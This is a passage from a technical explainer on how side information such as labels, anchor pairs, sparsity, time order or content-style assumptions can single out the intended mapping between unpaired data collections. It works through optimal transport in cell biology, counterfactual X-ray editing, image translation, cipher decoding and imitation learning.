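Forrow and Schiebinger (2021), in *LineageOT is a unified framework for lineage tracing and trajectory inference*, used the worm to test Waddington-OT, a transport method that Schiebinger had helped develop. They also tested a new method, LineageOT, which estimates the state of each later cell's ancestor from the cell's relatives, then matches that estimate to the early cells.

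A one-dimensional example shows why knowing which cells are related helps. Suppose an early cell at 0 has daughters that end up at −6 and 6, and an early cell at 10 has daughters at 4 and 16. The true matching has an average squared distance of 36. Plain transport lowers the average to 26 by assigning the daughters at −6 and 4 to the first cell and those at 6 and 16 to the second, which gets two of the four wrong. But if a family tree shows that the cells at −6 and 6 are sisters, we can match the average position of each pair instead. Those averages are 0 and 10, exactly where the two mothers were.

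In simulations, Forrow and Schiebinger found that plain transport did as well as LineageOT when one cluster split into two, but was worse at identifying ancestors when separate lineages converged on the same state. When descendants ended up nearer to another family's ancestor than to their own, as in the example above, plain transport matched whole clusters wrongly.

The real worm data contained such convergences, for instance in the developing skin. On 5,123 cells with complete lineage labels, LineageOT had a lower error than plain transport. The comparison probably understated LineageOT's advantage, because the biologists had labeled the cells partly by gene activity, so the labels added less new information than barcodes would.

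Other groups have compared transport with barcodes from developing mouse blood. *MultistageOT* reports a test on immature cells from day 2 whose barcoded relatives appeared on day 4 or 6. The method's predictions of each cell's fate closely resembled the fates of its relatives. StationaryOT, another transport method, predicted that most of these cells could still develop in many directions, which matched the observed fates less well. Two transport methods can thus disagree about the same cells, and the barcodes were needed to tell which was closer.

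Cell division creates a separate problem. Suppose half the early cells are type A and half are type B, and each A cell divides into four while B cells do not divide. The later snapshot is then 80% A and 20% B. A mapping that matches these shares has to turn 60% of the B cells into A cells, even if no cell ever changed type. The tumor problem in medical images has the same cause, since the two collections differ in composition. Waddington-OT corrects for this by weighting each early cell by its estimated number of descendants, as *Cellular proliferation biases clonal lineage tracing and trajectory inference* explains. *Generative modeling of single-cell time series with PRESCIENT* reports that PRESCIENT's predicted fates agreed with barcodes once the model accounted for cell division.

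Barcodes are also an imperfect reference. The title of the paper on proliferation indicates that cell division biases lineage tracing too. A family that divides quickly has more members to sample, so it is more likely to appear at both time points and can be overrepresented among the known matches.

Gowri, Fishman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning developmental dynamics from lineage context*, avoided choosing a transport cost. They trained a generative model on family trees from mouse embryos between 7.5 and 10 days old. The model fills in the unmeasured states of ancestors, and training compares these with real cells from younger embryos. They found that matching the distribution of cell states at every age was not enough, because a model could do so and still completely distort the tree. So they also required the model to reproduce pairs of sister cells and sequences of states over time.

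Using the model, Gowri and colleagues found several places where different lineages converge on the same state that methods using gene activity alone had missed. Nobody can observe an ancestor's state in such data, so they used artificial data to check whether the model could learn paths that break the least-action assumption. As an indirect check on real cells, they simulated the loss of the gene Tbx5, and the result agreed with measurements of embryos that lack it.

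### Motion that snapshots do not show

Taking snapshots more often helps recover the matches if cells take the shortest route, since they move less in between, but it cannot reveal every kind of motion. If a round cloud of cells rotates about its center, every cell moves, yet the snapshots all look the same, whether they are taken a day or a second apart.

Nguyen and Malysheva (2026), in *Beyond Gradient Flow*, analyze this problem by splitting the average velocity F at each point into two parts:

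F = −∇Φ + h, with ∇·(ρh) = 0,

where ρ is the density of cells at that moment. The gradient part, −∇Φ, moves cells downhill on a landscape Φ and accounts for all the visible change in the distribution beyond known random diffusion. The circulating part, h, carries as many cells into each region as out of it, so the distribution stays the same. If ρ is constant, following h for any length of time gives a measure-preserving automorphism (MPA), such as the rotations of a round Gaussian.

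A least-action method always reports that h is zero. The two parts are uncorrelated under ρ, because integration by parts gives

∫ρ ∇Φ·h = −∫Φ ∇·(ρh) = 0.

The average squared speed is therefore E‖∇Φ‖² + E‖h‖². The snapshots fix the first term, so minimizing the average squared speed sets the second to zero. Nguyen and Malysheva show that, for smoothly changing distributions, an explanation without circulation always exists if the velocity field can change over time. A model without circulation can therefore match every snapshot perfectly and still miss all the circulation in the true process, even with unlimited data.

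They avoid this problem by assuming that a single velocity field, unchanged over time, produced all the snapshots. Circulation that is invisible for one shape can then show up when the shape changes. For example, rotation leaves a round cloud unchanged but turns an elongated one. For Gaussian clouds in m dimensions, they prove that m generically different shapes are enough to detect every polynomial circulating field, and that fewer are not.

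This result assumes that the observer also knows how fast the distribution is changing at each of those times. Snapshots alone contain less information. An elongated cloud looks the same after half a turn, so hourly snapshots are the same whether it rotates 10 or 190 degrees per hour.

Nguyen and Malysheva tested the idea on simulated systems with a known circulation. They measured error relative to the size of that circulation, so an estimate of zero circulation has an error of 1. With five snapshots of 40,000 points each, the snapshot estimates had average errors between 0.73 and 0.78 over twelve runs. A method that was also given the exact linear form of the system had an error of 0.31. In single runs with 200,000 points per snapshot, the error of the snapshot estimates fell to about 0.3. But when the five snapshots covered only about a seventh of the original time span, the error rose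 to around 30, because the cloud of points barely changed shape.

On a nonlinear system, the method did no better than assuming no circulation when each snapshot contained independently drawn particles, with an error between 1.01 and 1.65. It had at first seemed to work there too, but only because the simulation followed the same particles from one snapshot to the next, which leaked the pairing into the data.

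### When transport can answer "what if" questions

Medical researchers might want to know what a patient's chest X-ray would look like if the patient were ten years older and nothing else had changed. This counterfactual question involves another missing pairing, because a hospital has X-rays of patients at every age but never two X-rays of the same patient on the same day at different ages.

The standard approach assumes a mechanism x = f(a, u), where x is the image, a contains its known causes, such as age, and u stands for everything else about the individual. To predict how the image would look if a were a*, one infers u from the observed x and a, then computes x* = f(a*, u). Even if f is invertible in u, this prediction is not necessarily unique. If u has a rotationally symmetric Gaussian distribution, rotating u in the mechanism for one age group leaves the distribution of X-rays at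 every age unchanged, but it changes which older X-ray corresponds to which younger one.

De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, remove this freedom with Brenier's theorem. They use the dynamic version of optimal transport, which finds a flow from the distribution of u to the distribution of x with the lowest average squared speed. The endpoint of the flow is the same mapping T₀ as before, but neural networks can learn it in small steps. Their result for the case without hidden common causes makes these assumptions:

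- The individual part u has as many dimensions as x and is independent of the known causes a.
- The distribution of u is fixed in advance (the main theorem takes it to be uniform on a cube).
- The distributions of u and of x for each a have positive, bounded densities on bounded convex regions.
- For each a, the true mechanism is the optimal transport mapping from u to x.

Together, these assumptions determine f, and therefore x*. The last one rules out the most alternatives, but it cannot be tested with observational data, because a mechanism that rotates u first would produce the same data. Choosing a different distribution for u can also change the counterfactuals.

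De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues also conclude that the mapping from x to x* preserves order in the vector sense of Brenier's theorem. This does not follow in general, because applying two order-preserving mappings in sequence may not preserve order. For example, suppose the mapping from x to u multiplies by the symmetric matrix with rows (1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1), and the mapping from u to x* multiplies the second coordinate by 4. If two individuals' x values differ by (0.2, −0.1), their u values differ by (0.11, 0.08) and their x* values differ by (0.11, 0.32). The dot product of the x and x* differences is −0.01, but it must be positive for the mapping to preserve order. The counterfactual is still unique, but the claim that no intervention reverses the order of individuals needs a stronger assumption.

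In a test with known answers, each individual was an ellipse, and the model had to draw the rest of it from one point. When the position of that point was random, an earlier method had an average error of 607%. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues' flow had an error of 2.30% without transport and 0.76% with it, so most of the improvement over the earlier method did not depend on choosing the cheapest mapping. Transport made a much larger difference when the flow could take only two steps, reducing the error from 33.6% to 1.06%.

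Real chest X-rays come with no known answers to check edited images against. When De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues changed a patient's recorded race, a classifier's score for detecting race in the edited images was within 0.05 points of its score on real ones. For an earlier model, the gap was 8.64 points. They also checked whether undoing an edit restored the original image. Any invertible mapping passes this check, as with the cycle loss in image translation, including one that gives each patient someone else's older X-ray. The researchers warn that good scores on such tests are not evidence of causal validity.

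## What side information provably singles out the intended mapping?

Choosing the mapping that minimizes a chosen objective always gives an answer, but nothing in P or Q shows that the answer is right. Several recent theorems prove that additional information can determine the intended mapping T*, or the part of it that matters. This information may be a label on every item, a single known pair, the order of events in time, or an assumption about which mappings are possible. The theorems differ in how much information they require and how much of it a developer could check.

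### Labels that both collections share

Suppose the temperature readings come equally often from winter and summer. The Celsius readings follow bell curves of the same width, with a mean of 10 in winter and 25 in summer. Without season labels, the combined readings are symmetric around 17.5, so the mirrored rule 95 − 1.8x matches the distribution of Fahrenheit readings perfectly. With labels, a rule must map winter Celsius readings to winter Fahrenheit readings, and likewise for summer. The mirrored rule fails because it swaps the seasons.

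| Rule | Winter mean (should be 50) | Summer mean (should be 77) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8x + 32 (intended) | 50 | 77 |
| 95 − 1.8x (mirrors all readings) | 77 | 50 |
| 68 − 1.8x (mirrors winter) | 50 | 23 |
| 122 − 1.8x (mirrors summer) | 104 | 77 |

Each season's distribution has its own mirror symmetry, but the two distributions share none. Shrestha and Fu turned this observation into a method called diversified distribution matching. Let P_u be the distribution of inputs with label u, and Q_u the distribution of outputs with that label. The method looks for one mapping T with T#P_u = Q_u for every u, using a separate discriminator for each label. A measure-preserving automorphism (MPA) m now yields a wrong solution only if it preserves every P_u. The label has to be something the translation should preserve, such as hair color when turning photographs of faces into cartoons. Labels don't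 pair individual photographs with cartoons, because thousands of photographs can share one label.

The theorem requires the labels to be "sufficiently diverse", meaning that for any two separate connected regions A and B, at least one label gives them different probabilities. For the proof, suppose a map m preserves the distribution P_u for every label u but moves some input. Then m carries a small ball A around that input to a separate region B. Because m preserves every P_u, A and B have the same probability under every label, which contradicts the condition.

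Taken literally, this condition cannot be met with any finite number of labels in two or more dimensions if the densities are continuous and positive, because there are always two winding, interlocking regions that have equal probability under every label. Shrestha and Fu (2025), in *Diversified Flow Matching with Translation Identifiability*, describe two labels as enough, but two round Gaussians in the plane are both unchanged by reflection across the line through their centers.

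An invertible m that preserves the input distributions for two labels, P₁ and P₂, must also preserve the ratio of their densities, p₁(x)/p₂(x), at almost every input. For the two seasons, this ratio rises or falls steadily with temperature, so no two readings have the same ratio and m cannot change any of them. With three round Gaussians of equal width in the plane, the ratios determine both coordinates unless the centers lie on a line. In general, I labels provide only I − 1 independent ratios, so ruling out every reshuffling of inputs with n continuous features takes at least n + 1 labels. Labels that never overlap rule out even less. For example, labeling images by digit prevents a mapping from turning a 7 into a 3, but it does not determine which 7 each image should become.

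Labels still helped a great deal in practice. Shrestha and Fu tested their system, DIMENSION, on two tasks with known pairs. The first turned handwritten digits into digits rotated by 90 degrees, with the ten digits as labels. The second turned outlines of footwear into rotated photographs, with four footwear types, such as boots and sandals, as labels. The table shows the perceptual distance between each translation and its true partner (lower is better).

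| System | Digits | Footwear |
|---|---|---|
| DIMENSION | 0.11 | 0.29 |
| CycleGAN's basic loss | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| U-GAT-IT | 0.25 | 0.56 |
| ZeroDIM, given the same labels | not applicable | 0.38 |

ZeroDIM had the same labels and did worse, so the benefit depends on how training uses them. U-GAT-IT's rotated digits resembled the target collection more closely than DIMENSION's (11.7 against 16.1 on a standard measure of mismatch between collections), but were more than twice as far from their true partners. For a third task, translating between celebrity photographs and cartoon faces, the existing vision model CLIP supplied the sex and hair color labels, so nobody had to write them by hand.

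The theorem assumes that each input has exactly one correct output. This assumption fits cartoons poorly, since many drawings can depict the same person.

### When the training method swaps the labels

The 2025 paper applies the same idea to flow matching, which learns a velocity at every point and time and uses it to move inputs gradually toward the outputs. The standard method draws a straight path from a random input to a random output and trains the network to match the velocity along it.

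That recipe can undo the benefit of the labels. Suppose inputs labeled A lie around (0, 1) and should move to (2, −1), while inputs labeled B lie around (0, −1) and should move to (2, 1). The straight paths meet halfway at (1, 0), where A's velocity is (2, −2) and B's is (2, 2). A velocity field has only one velocity at each point, so the network learns an average, which points straight ahead. The two groups then turn away from each other, and each arrives at the other's destination. Shrestha and Fu observed this swap with two clusters of points, even though every path in the training data matched the labels.

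The solution gives each label its own learned curved path, so that the groups need not occupy the same place at the same time. Adding up the losses for all the labels was still unreliable, because training could reduce the total by reshaping some paths without finding a velocity that was right for every label. The method therefore requires the shared velocity to equal the one that each label would need separately. The original method's guarantee then holds, under the same conditions on the labels.

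### One known pair and a sparse mapping

Labeling every item can be expensive, and for some data, such as cells at different stages of development, it is unclear what the labels should be. Instead of labels, Shrestha and colleagues use an assumption about the mapping and a single anchor pair, which is a known input together with its intended output.

One anchor pair is not enough without such an assumption. For example, a round Gaussian distribution in the plane stays the same if we rotate each circle around its center by an angle that depends on the circle's radius. If the angle is zero only at the anchor's radius, the anchor stays in place while almost every other point moves. Ten anchors are not enough either, because the angle can be zero at all of their radii and nonzero elsewhere.

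The added assumption is that the intended mapping is sparse, meaning each input feature affects only some of the output features. More precisely, for every input feature there must be a group of output features that have only that input feature in common. For example, suppose y₁ depends on x₁ and x₂, y₂ on x₂ and x₃, and y₃ on x₁ and x₃. Then y₁ and y₃ share only x₁, y₁ and y₂ share only x₂, and y₂ and y₃ share only x₃. The condition fails if every input affects every output, or if two inputs affect exactly the same outputs.

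Among the invertible mappings that match Q and fit the anchor, the method picks the one with the fewest such dependencies. The proof that this is T* has three steps:

1. Sparsity removes mixtures of features. A rotation, for instance, makes each output depend on more inputs than before. By an earlier theorem on independent component analysis, which also needs a technical condition on how the dependencies vary, the remaining solutions can only reorder the input features and transform each one separately.
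2. Matching the distributions leaves only two smooth versions of each transformation, one increasing and one decreasing. With D features, at most 2^D × D! candidates remain, which is 8 for two features and about 3.7 billion for ten.
3. The anchor removes all the wrong candidates at once. Each of them agrees with T* only on a set of inputs with probability zero, so a randomly drawn anchor almost certainly exposes it.

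For example, suppose brightness and contrast are each spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the anchor is a photograph at (0.3, 0.8). The eight candidates send it to eight different places, such as (0.7, 0.8) for the one that mirrors brightness and (0.8, 0.3) for the one that swaps the features. An anchor at (0.5, 0.5) would not distinguish the candidates, because all eight leave it there.

An anchor has zero probability of landing exactly on such a point, but it can land close to one. With 100 independent features, the chance that at least one of the anchor's values lies within one percentile point of the median is 87%. Mirroring that feature would move the anchor by less than two percentile points, and a slight error in the pair could hide a change that small. The theorem assumes exact pairs and unlimited data, and Shrestha and colleagues leave noisy anchors to future work.

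In their simplest test, with two features, the average translation error was 0.83 without the anchor and 0.17 with it. On the rotated digits, one anchor gave an error of 0.20, compared with 0.35 for DIMENSION with its ten labels and 0.60 for CycleGAN. This task suits the assumption unusually well, since each pixel of a rotated image depends on exactly one pixel of the original. Footwear was harder, and the system needed ten anchors to reach a perceptual distance of 0.32, close to DIMENSION's 0.29. Shrestha and colleagues attribute this difficulty to imperfect optimization and to real mappings being only approximately sparse.

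They also translated between measurements of gene activity and DNA accessibility in lung cancer cells. The anchor meaningfully improved the results only when they also penalized dense mappings, as the theory predicts.

Measuring sparsity by checking how each pixel affects every other would take thousands of runs of the network per image, so the method changes a few random pixels at once and penalizes how much of the output changes. The researchers also had to replace a common network layer that rescales a whole image by its average, because it links all the pixels.

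### Distributions without symmetry

Some distributions have so little symmetry that only one mapping in a restricted class matches them, even without labels or paired examples. Gulrajani and Hashimoto (2022), in *Identifiability Conditions for Domain Adaptation*, examine this for linear mappings. In their setting, a classifier trained on labeled images of one kind has to work on unlabeled images of another kind. The classifier can be reused if a mapping correctly turns the new images into the old kind.

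The reshuffling argument applies here too, but restricted to linear reshufflings. If the identity is the only linear transformation that leaves the old distribution unchanged, only one invertible linear mapping turns the new distribution into the old one.

In the temperature example, if the readings follow a bell curve, the mirror 40 − x leaves their distribution unchanged, so a second straight-line rule also fits. If the readings instead have a long tail of hot days, the mirror moves the tail to the cold side, and 1.8x + 32 is the only straight-line rule that fits. Swapping opposite percentiles still gives a second, curved rule, so the learner must also know that the rule is a straight line.

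For data with several features, Gulrajani and Hashimoto begin with mappings that can only rotate and reflect. Two conditions on the data rule out every such symmetry. The data must have a different spread along each principal axis, which excludes rotations that mix the axes, and it must be lopsided along each axis, which excludes reflections.

A general linear mapping can also stretch the data, so differences in spread no longer help identify it. Standardizing the data makes the spread equal in every direction, which turns every linear symmetry into a rotation or reflection. The third moments, the averages of products of three features, can then distinguish the directions. For independent standardized features, these moments reduce to one skewness value per feature. If these values are all different and none is zero, any swap, reflection or mixture of features would change the moments. Gulrajani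 and Hashimoto show that some standard models of topics in documents meet the general version of this condition.

Third moments are hard to estimate from real data, so they also devised a direct test, called CERTIFY:

1. Standardize the data and divide it into parts.
2. Apply a random rotation or reflection to one part.
3. Use a mapping algorithm to match an untouched part to the transformed one.
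4. Undo the known transformation and measure how far the result is from the identity.
5. Repeat with other parts and other random transformations.

The randomness matters because a mapping algorithm may be biased toward one of several symmetric solutions, in which case it would return the same answer every time and hide the symmetry. After a random transformation, the bias no longer favors any particular solution, so a symmetry shows up as disagreement between rounds.

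For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the researchers first reduced each image to 32 features, which kept 74% of the variation. The test then put an upper limit on how far apart two linear mappings could send the same image. With 70,000 images, the limit was 0.56 at 95% confidence, which is too large to be useful because the median distance from an image to the nearest one showing a different digit was 0.51. With a million images, most of them distorted copies, the limit fell to 0.16. More data helped here because the symmetry was absent and the only difficulty was proving it.

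Translating digits is still not safe in general. Moriakov and colleagues saw CycleGAN turn 2s into 6s on the same dataset. Their network could compute nonlinear reshufflings, which CERTIFY does not test for.

When several mappings remain possible, Gulrajani and Hashimoto suggest planning for the worst of them. They prove that a classifier's error on the new images is at most

(error on the old images) + (largest disagreement with the labels that any possible mapping implies),

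provided that one of the possible mappings is correct. Nobody can list every mapping a neural network might learn, so they approximate the second term with eight training runs from different random starts. On a task with ten kinds of object, translating between photographs and quick drawings, training against this worst case reduced the average gap between a classifier's confidence and its accuracy from 0.24 to 0.04. Like the agreement test of Galanti and colleagues, this approximation misses errors that all the runs share.

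### Order in time

The log of the three-request assistant had equal numbers of answers, poems and refusals, which left six possible assignments. Suppose the log also keeps the responses in order, and a separate record shows the order in which users typically make requests. In this table, the rows are the current request and the columns are the next one.

| | Factual question | Poem request | Dangerous request |
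|---|---|---|---|
| Factual question | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| Poem request | 10% | 50% | 40% |
| Dangerous request | 20% | 40% | 40% |

Each kind still makes up a third of all requests. But if the assistant responds to all requests of the same kind in the same way, the order of the responses determines which response goes with which kind. The response that follows itself 70% of the time must belong to factual questions, the one that follows itself 50% of the time to poem requests, and the remaining one to dangerous requests.

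Mariooryad, Kao and colleagues (2022), in *Learning the joint distribution of two sequences*, analyze this for a substitution cipher, a code that replaces each letter with a fixed symbol. Let B be the table of how often each letter follows each other letter in ordinary text, C the same table for the coded text, and O the unknown code, written as a permutation matrix. Then

C = OᵀBO.

The singular value decomposition writes B as UΛVᵀ, where Λ contains the singular values and the columns of U and V are perpendicular directions. Substituting this into the formula gives C = (OᵀU)Λ(OᵀV)ᵀ, so the code reorders the entries of each direction but does not change the singular values. If the singular values are all different and none is zero, each direction for B has exactly one counterpart for C, apart from its sign. Reordering a direction's entries does not change their sum, so comparing sums determines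 the signs, and then O.

The last step fails when a sum is zero, so it needs one more condition than Mariooryad and colleagues state. Suppose a language has two equally common letters, each of which follows itself 80% of the time. The singular values are 0.5 and 0.3, which are different and not zero, yet swapping the letters leaves the table unchanged. Mariooryad and colleagues do list equal frequencies among the cases where a two-letter code is not identifiable. With more letters, a code can be identifiable even when some sums are zero. Two sums are zero in the three-request example, but the repetition rates still reveal the code.

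If the code is random, so that a letter produces different symbols with fixed probabilities, the learner needs longer sequences. For two letters, the frequencies of pairs can leave two solutions, and the frequencies of triples can be used to tell which is correct. This works unless the letters are equally common or each letter is independent of the one before.

All these results assume that each output depends only on the input at the same moment. A model that can produce realistic sequences on its own could match the coded text perfectly while ignoring the original. A model restricted to nearby inputs has to use them, because it can't otherwise reproduce patterns that stretch over time.

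Mariooryad and colleagues first tested the idea on 140,000 characters of English. Half was plain text, and the other half was different sentences written in code. About 80% of the training runs recovered the code almost perfectly. One failed run had matched vowels with consonants and vice versa. The failures came from a poor search rather than a second valid solution. Unlike a mirrored temperature rule, the failed runs had a visibly higher loss, so a developer could discard them without knowing the true code.

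They then trained a model to relate written text to phonemes, the units of sound in speech, using 166 hours of recordings and only a few minutes of matched examples. The table gives the share of phonemes the model got wrong.

| Matched recordings | Matched data only | Matched and unmatched data |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 49.6% | 9.4% |
| 20 minutes | 18.8% | 5.6% |
| 100 minutes | 6.8% | 3.5% |

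In the opposite direction, from sound to spelling, the model correctly spelled the name "Buck Mulligan", which appeared in the unmatched text and the unmatched speech but never in a matched example. When the researchers let the part of the model that produces phonemes also use its own earlier outputs, the error with five minutes of matched data rose from 9.4% to 55.6%, which supports the argument for restricting that part's inputs. With only two minutes of matched data, the model never got past poor solutions.

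### Separating content from style

The last group of theorems makes assumptions about how the data were generated. They assume that a function g combines two hidden variables, content c and style s, into each item x = g(c, s). Content has the same distribution in every collection, while the distribution of style differs between collections. To translate an item, a system keeps c and draws a new s from the other collection's style distribution. *Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains* lists image translation, cross-language retrieval and the matching of single-cell data among the uses of this model.

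One way to separate content from style is to require as little change as possible between collections, as *Multi-domain image generation and translation with identifiability guarantees* does. Limiting how much the style can change makes a system carry over more as content. *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation* (2022) applies a related model to classifiers. It proves that the hidden variables are partly identifiable, and that this is enough to determine the joint distribution of images and labels in an unlabeled collection.

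Such proofs need strong conditions. In *Subspace Identification for Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, Li, Cai and colleagues list enough collections, hidden variables that change monotonically, and label frequencies that stay the same across collections. Many of the proofs also assume that content and style are statistically independent, but in photographs they often are not, since the lighting on an object depends on its shape.

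Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence*, allow content and style to depend on each other. They assume instead that a small change in content and a small change in style move the image in perpendicular directions. The collections must also vary enough that, roughly, any set of content-style combinations not defined by content alone is more common in one collection than in another.

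Under these assumptions, the learned content is an invertible function of the true content, and the learned style is an invertible function of the true style. This is weaker than recovering c and s themselves, but it is enough for translation. For example, a system can store the digit 7 under a different code, as long as that code produces a 7 in every collection. Timilsina and colleagues prove that the content remains identifiable when the directions are only nearly perpendicular, but traces of it can leak into the learned style. The leak grows with the deviation from a right angle.

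Whether two directions are perpendicular also depends on the scale of each measurement. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but doubling the scale of the first measurement turns them into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which are not. Someone therefore has to choose the scales at which the assumption should hold.

The test with 0s and 1s by de Bézenac and colleagues shows why the collections must vary. Digit and position were each split evenly in both collections, so either could be the content. A third collection, with equal numbers of 0s and 1s but most of them on the left, would identify the digit as the content, because only the digit would then have the same distribution in all three.

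That definition of content may not match what the designers want to keep. In the brain scans that Cohen and colleagues used, the share of patients with tumors differed between the two collections. Because the tumor's distribution changed, a model of this kind would have to treat the tumor as style and could add or remove it. The theorem would still hold, but its "content" would not include the diagnosis.

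### Which assumptions can data test?

Unpaired data can confirm facts about P and Q, but it cannot confirm that a particular mapping is T*, because reshuffled versions of that mapping fit the same two collections. It can sometimes refute an assumption about T*, though. For example, if no straight-line rule turns the Celsius readings into the Fahrenheit readings, the intended rule is not a straight line.

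| Added information | What unpaired data can test | What developers must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Shared labels | whether the labeled groups differ, and whether each label is equally common in both collections | that T* preserves the labels |
| Anchor and sparsity | whether some sparse mapping matches Q and fits the anchor | that T* is sparse and the anchor is correct |
| No linear symmetry | whether the inputs have such a symmetry, within a margin of error | that T* is linear |
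| Order in time | whether the transition table has a symmetry | that each output depends only on nearby inputs |
| Content and style | whether the collections differ | that the shared part is what the designers want to keep |

A few extra input-output pairs can test a learned mapping, whichever assumption was used to find it. Suppose a developer sets aside 20 randomly chosen inputs, obtains their intended outputs, and finds that the mapping gets all of them right. Then, with 95% confidence, it is wrong on fewer than 14% of inputs drawn from P. With 300 such pairs, the bound falls to 1%. This check doesn't rely on symmetry or sparsity, but someone must be able to identify the intended outputs.

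## What must imitation learning match to copy the right behavior?

In imitation learning, a system learns to act by studying a demonstrator, such as a human driver. A recording of what the driver saw and did provides the input-output pairs that unpaired collections lack. But some methods discard the pairing, and some recordings, such as ordinary videos, don't include the actions. Actions also affect later inputs, unlike the sketches a translator produces from photographs. For example, turning the steering wheel changes what the driver sees a second later.

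Researchers call the inputs states, the outputs actions, and the mapping between them a policy. The policy π(a|s) gives the probability of taking action a in state s. In imitation learning, the intended mapping is the demonstrator's policy.

### Copying one action at a time

Behavioral cloning, the simplest method, adjusts the policy until the demonstrator's action is probable in every recorded state. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, point out that supervised fine-tuning of a language model is behavioral cloning. Each token (a word or part of a word) that the model writes is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the text so far.

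Cloning uses the pairing, but only for states that the demonstrator visited. Suppose a cloned driver makes a mistake in 1% of those states, and its first mistake leads to unfamiliar states where it gets every later step wrong. Over 100 steps it makes about 37 mistakes on average, whereas a driver that always recovered would average one. Known worst-case bounds for cloning grow with the square of the number of steps.

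### Matching how often each action occurs in each state

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, avoid fitting single steps and compare the whole pattern of behavior. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which is how often it visits each combination of state and action. Scaled so that its values add up to 1, it is

ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t · Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a),

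where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later steps less weight.

A driver at a traffic light shows why the combination matters. Suppose the light is red and green equally often, whatever the car does, and the demonstrator brakes at red and drives at green.

| Policy | Red, brake | Red, drive | Green, brake | Green, drive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 1/2 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Swapped | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
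| Coin flip | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

All three policies brake half the time, so a learner that matches only action frequencies may run every red light. Matching the frequency of each color as well does not help, because all three policies see red half the time. The three rows are different couplings of the same two distributions, like the assistants that gave the approved mix of answers, poems and refusals.

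The full occupancy measure does distinguish them. The probabilities π(a|s) add up to 1 over the actions, so adding up ρ(s, a) over the actions gives the total weight of state s. Dividing by that total recovers the policy:

π(a|s) = ρ(s, a) / Σ_a′ ρ(s, a′).

At a red light, this gives a braking probability of (1/2)/(1/2 + 0) = 1 for the demonstrator, 0 for the swapped policy and 1/2 for the coin flip. Two policies with the same occupancy measure must therefore agree in every state they visit.

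Older methods, known as apprenticeship learning, match the averages of a few chosen features instead. Ho and Ermon explain that these methods generally fail to reproduce the demonstrator if the features are too limited. With the features "the light is red" and "the car brakes", all three policies have the same averages. Adding a third feature, "the car brakes at a red light", separates them, but someone has to think of it. The new feature's average is 1/2 for the demonstrator, 0 for the swapped policy and 1/4 for the coin flip.

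A discriminator can find such features by itself if it receives the state and action together. It learns to distinguish the demonstrator's state-action pairs from the learner's, and the learner earns a higher reward for pairs that the discriminator classifies as the demonstrator's. The discriminators in unpaired image translation could not find such features because they received only outputs.

Matching the demonstrations' occupancy measure exactly would be a mistake in practice, because a finite set of demonstrations leaves out most state-action pairs in a large environment and the learner could never visit them. Ho and Ermon therefore use a smooth penalty on differences between the learner's occupancy measure and the demonstrations'. Their learner also has to act in the environment or a simulator during training, which behavioral cloning does not require.

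The discriminator can give a poor signal early in training, when the learner visits states the demonstrator never visited. If the learner's states barely overlap with the demonstrator's, the discriminator can easily tell them apart, and its score hardly changes when the learner improves slightly. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* describes transport distances as a remedy, because they measure how far the learner's states are from the demonstrator's. Using these distances requires choosing a cost function under which the right states count as close.

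### When nobody records the actions

A video of a driver shows states but not which pedal the driver presses. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) handles such data by matching how often each state s is followed by each state s′. Whether this recovers the actions depends on what the states include. If they contain only the color of the light, the swapped driver produces the same transitions as the demonstrator. If they also show whether the car is moving, a car that comes to a stop must have braked, so the transitions reveal the policy.

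Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, work out exactly what can be missing. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, written KL, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are equal. When learner and demonstrator have the same body and environment,

KL(s, a) = KL(s, s′) + KL(a | s, s′).

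Each term compares the learner with the demonstrator. KL(s, a) is the mismatch in state-action pairs, KL(s, s′) is the mismatch in transitions, and KL(a | s, s′) is the mismatch in which action causes a given transition. The formula follows from splitting the mismatch over whole triples (s, a, s′) in two ways:

1. Splitting off the next state gives KL(s, a) plus the mismatch in s′ given s and a. That mismatch is zero because both policies act in the same environment.
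2. Splitting off the action gives KL(s, s′) + KL(a | s, s′).

If only one action can cause each transition, KL(a | s, s′) is zero, so matching transitions is as good as matching state-action pairs. Otherwise a gap can remain. Suppose the demonstrator stops with the foot brake 90% of the time and the handbrake 10% of the time, and both stop the car in the same way. A learner with these proportions reversed matches every transition, but KL(s, a) is about 0.88, and the learner wears out the handbrake sooner. Yang and colleagues give the example of a robot hand, where countless combinations of joint forces produce the same change of pose.

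Their remedy adds a reward for varied behavior. They prove that, once the transitions match, the remaining gap is at most a constant minus the entropy (a measure of spread) of the learner's state-action pairs. In the two-brake example, the reward leads the learner to use each brake half the time, which cuts the gap from 0.88 to 0.26. The reward doesn't recover the demonstrator's preference for the foot brake, but on seven simulated control tasks their method consistently did better than other methods that learn without the demonstrator's actions.

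Some methods ignore even the order of the states. One approach in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* matches each state in a learner's recording to states in a demonstration at the lowest transport cost, then gives higher rewards to states with closer matches. If the demonstration shows a drawer being opened, a robot that closes the drawer passes through the same drawer positions in reverse and could receive the full reward. Matching pairs of consecutive states avoids this, since "half open, then fully open" differs from "fully open, then half open". TemporalOT instead matches only states at similar times, which works as long as the two recordings proceed at roughly the same pace.

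### A demonstrator with a different body

A robot that learns from a person has different joints and motors, so it cannot copy the person's states or actions directly. Imitation also requires matching each of the person's states to one of the robot's, and recordings of the person's actions do not provide that matching.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptive Imitation Learning*, learn the correspondence from unmatched demonstrations by both bodies. Their system chooses an action in three steps:

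1. A map f turns the robot's current state into a state of the person.
2. A policy learned from the person's demonstrations chooses what the person would do there.
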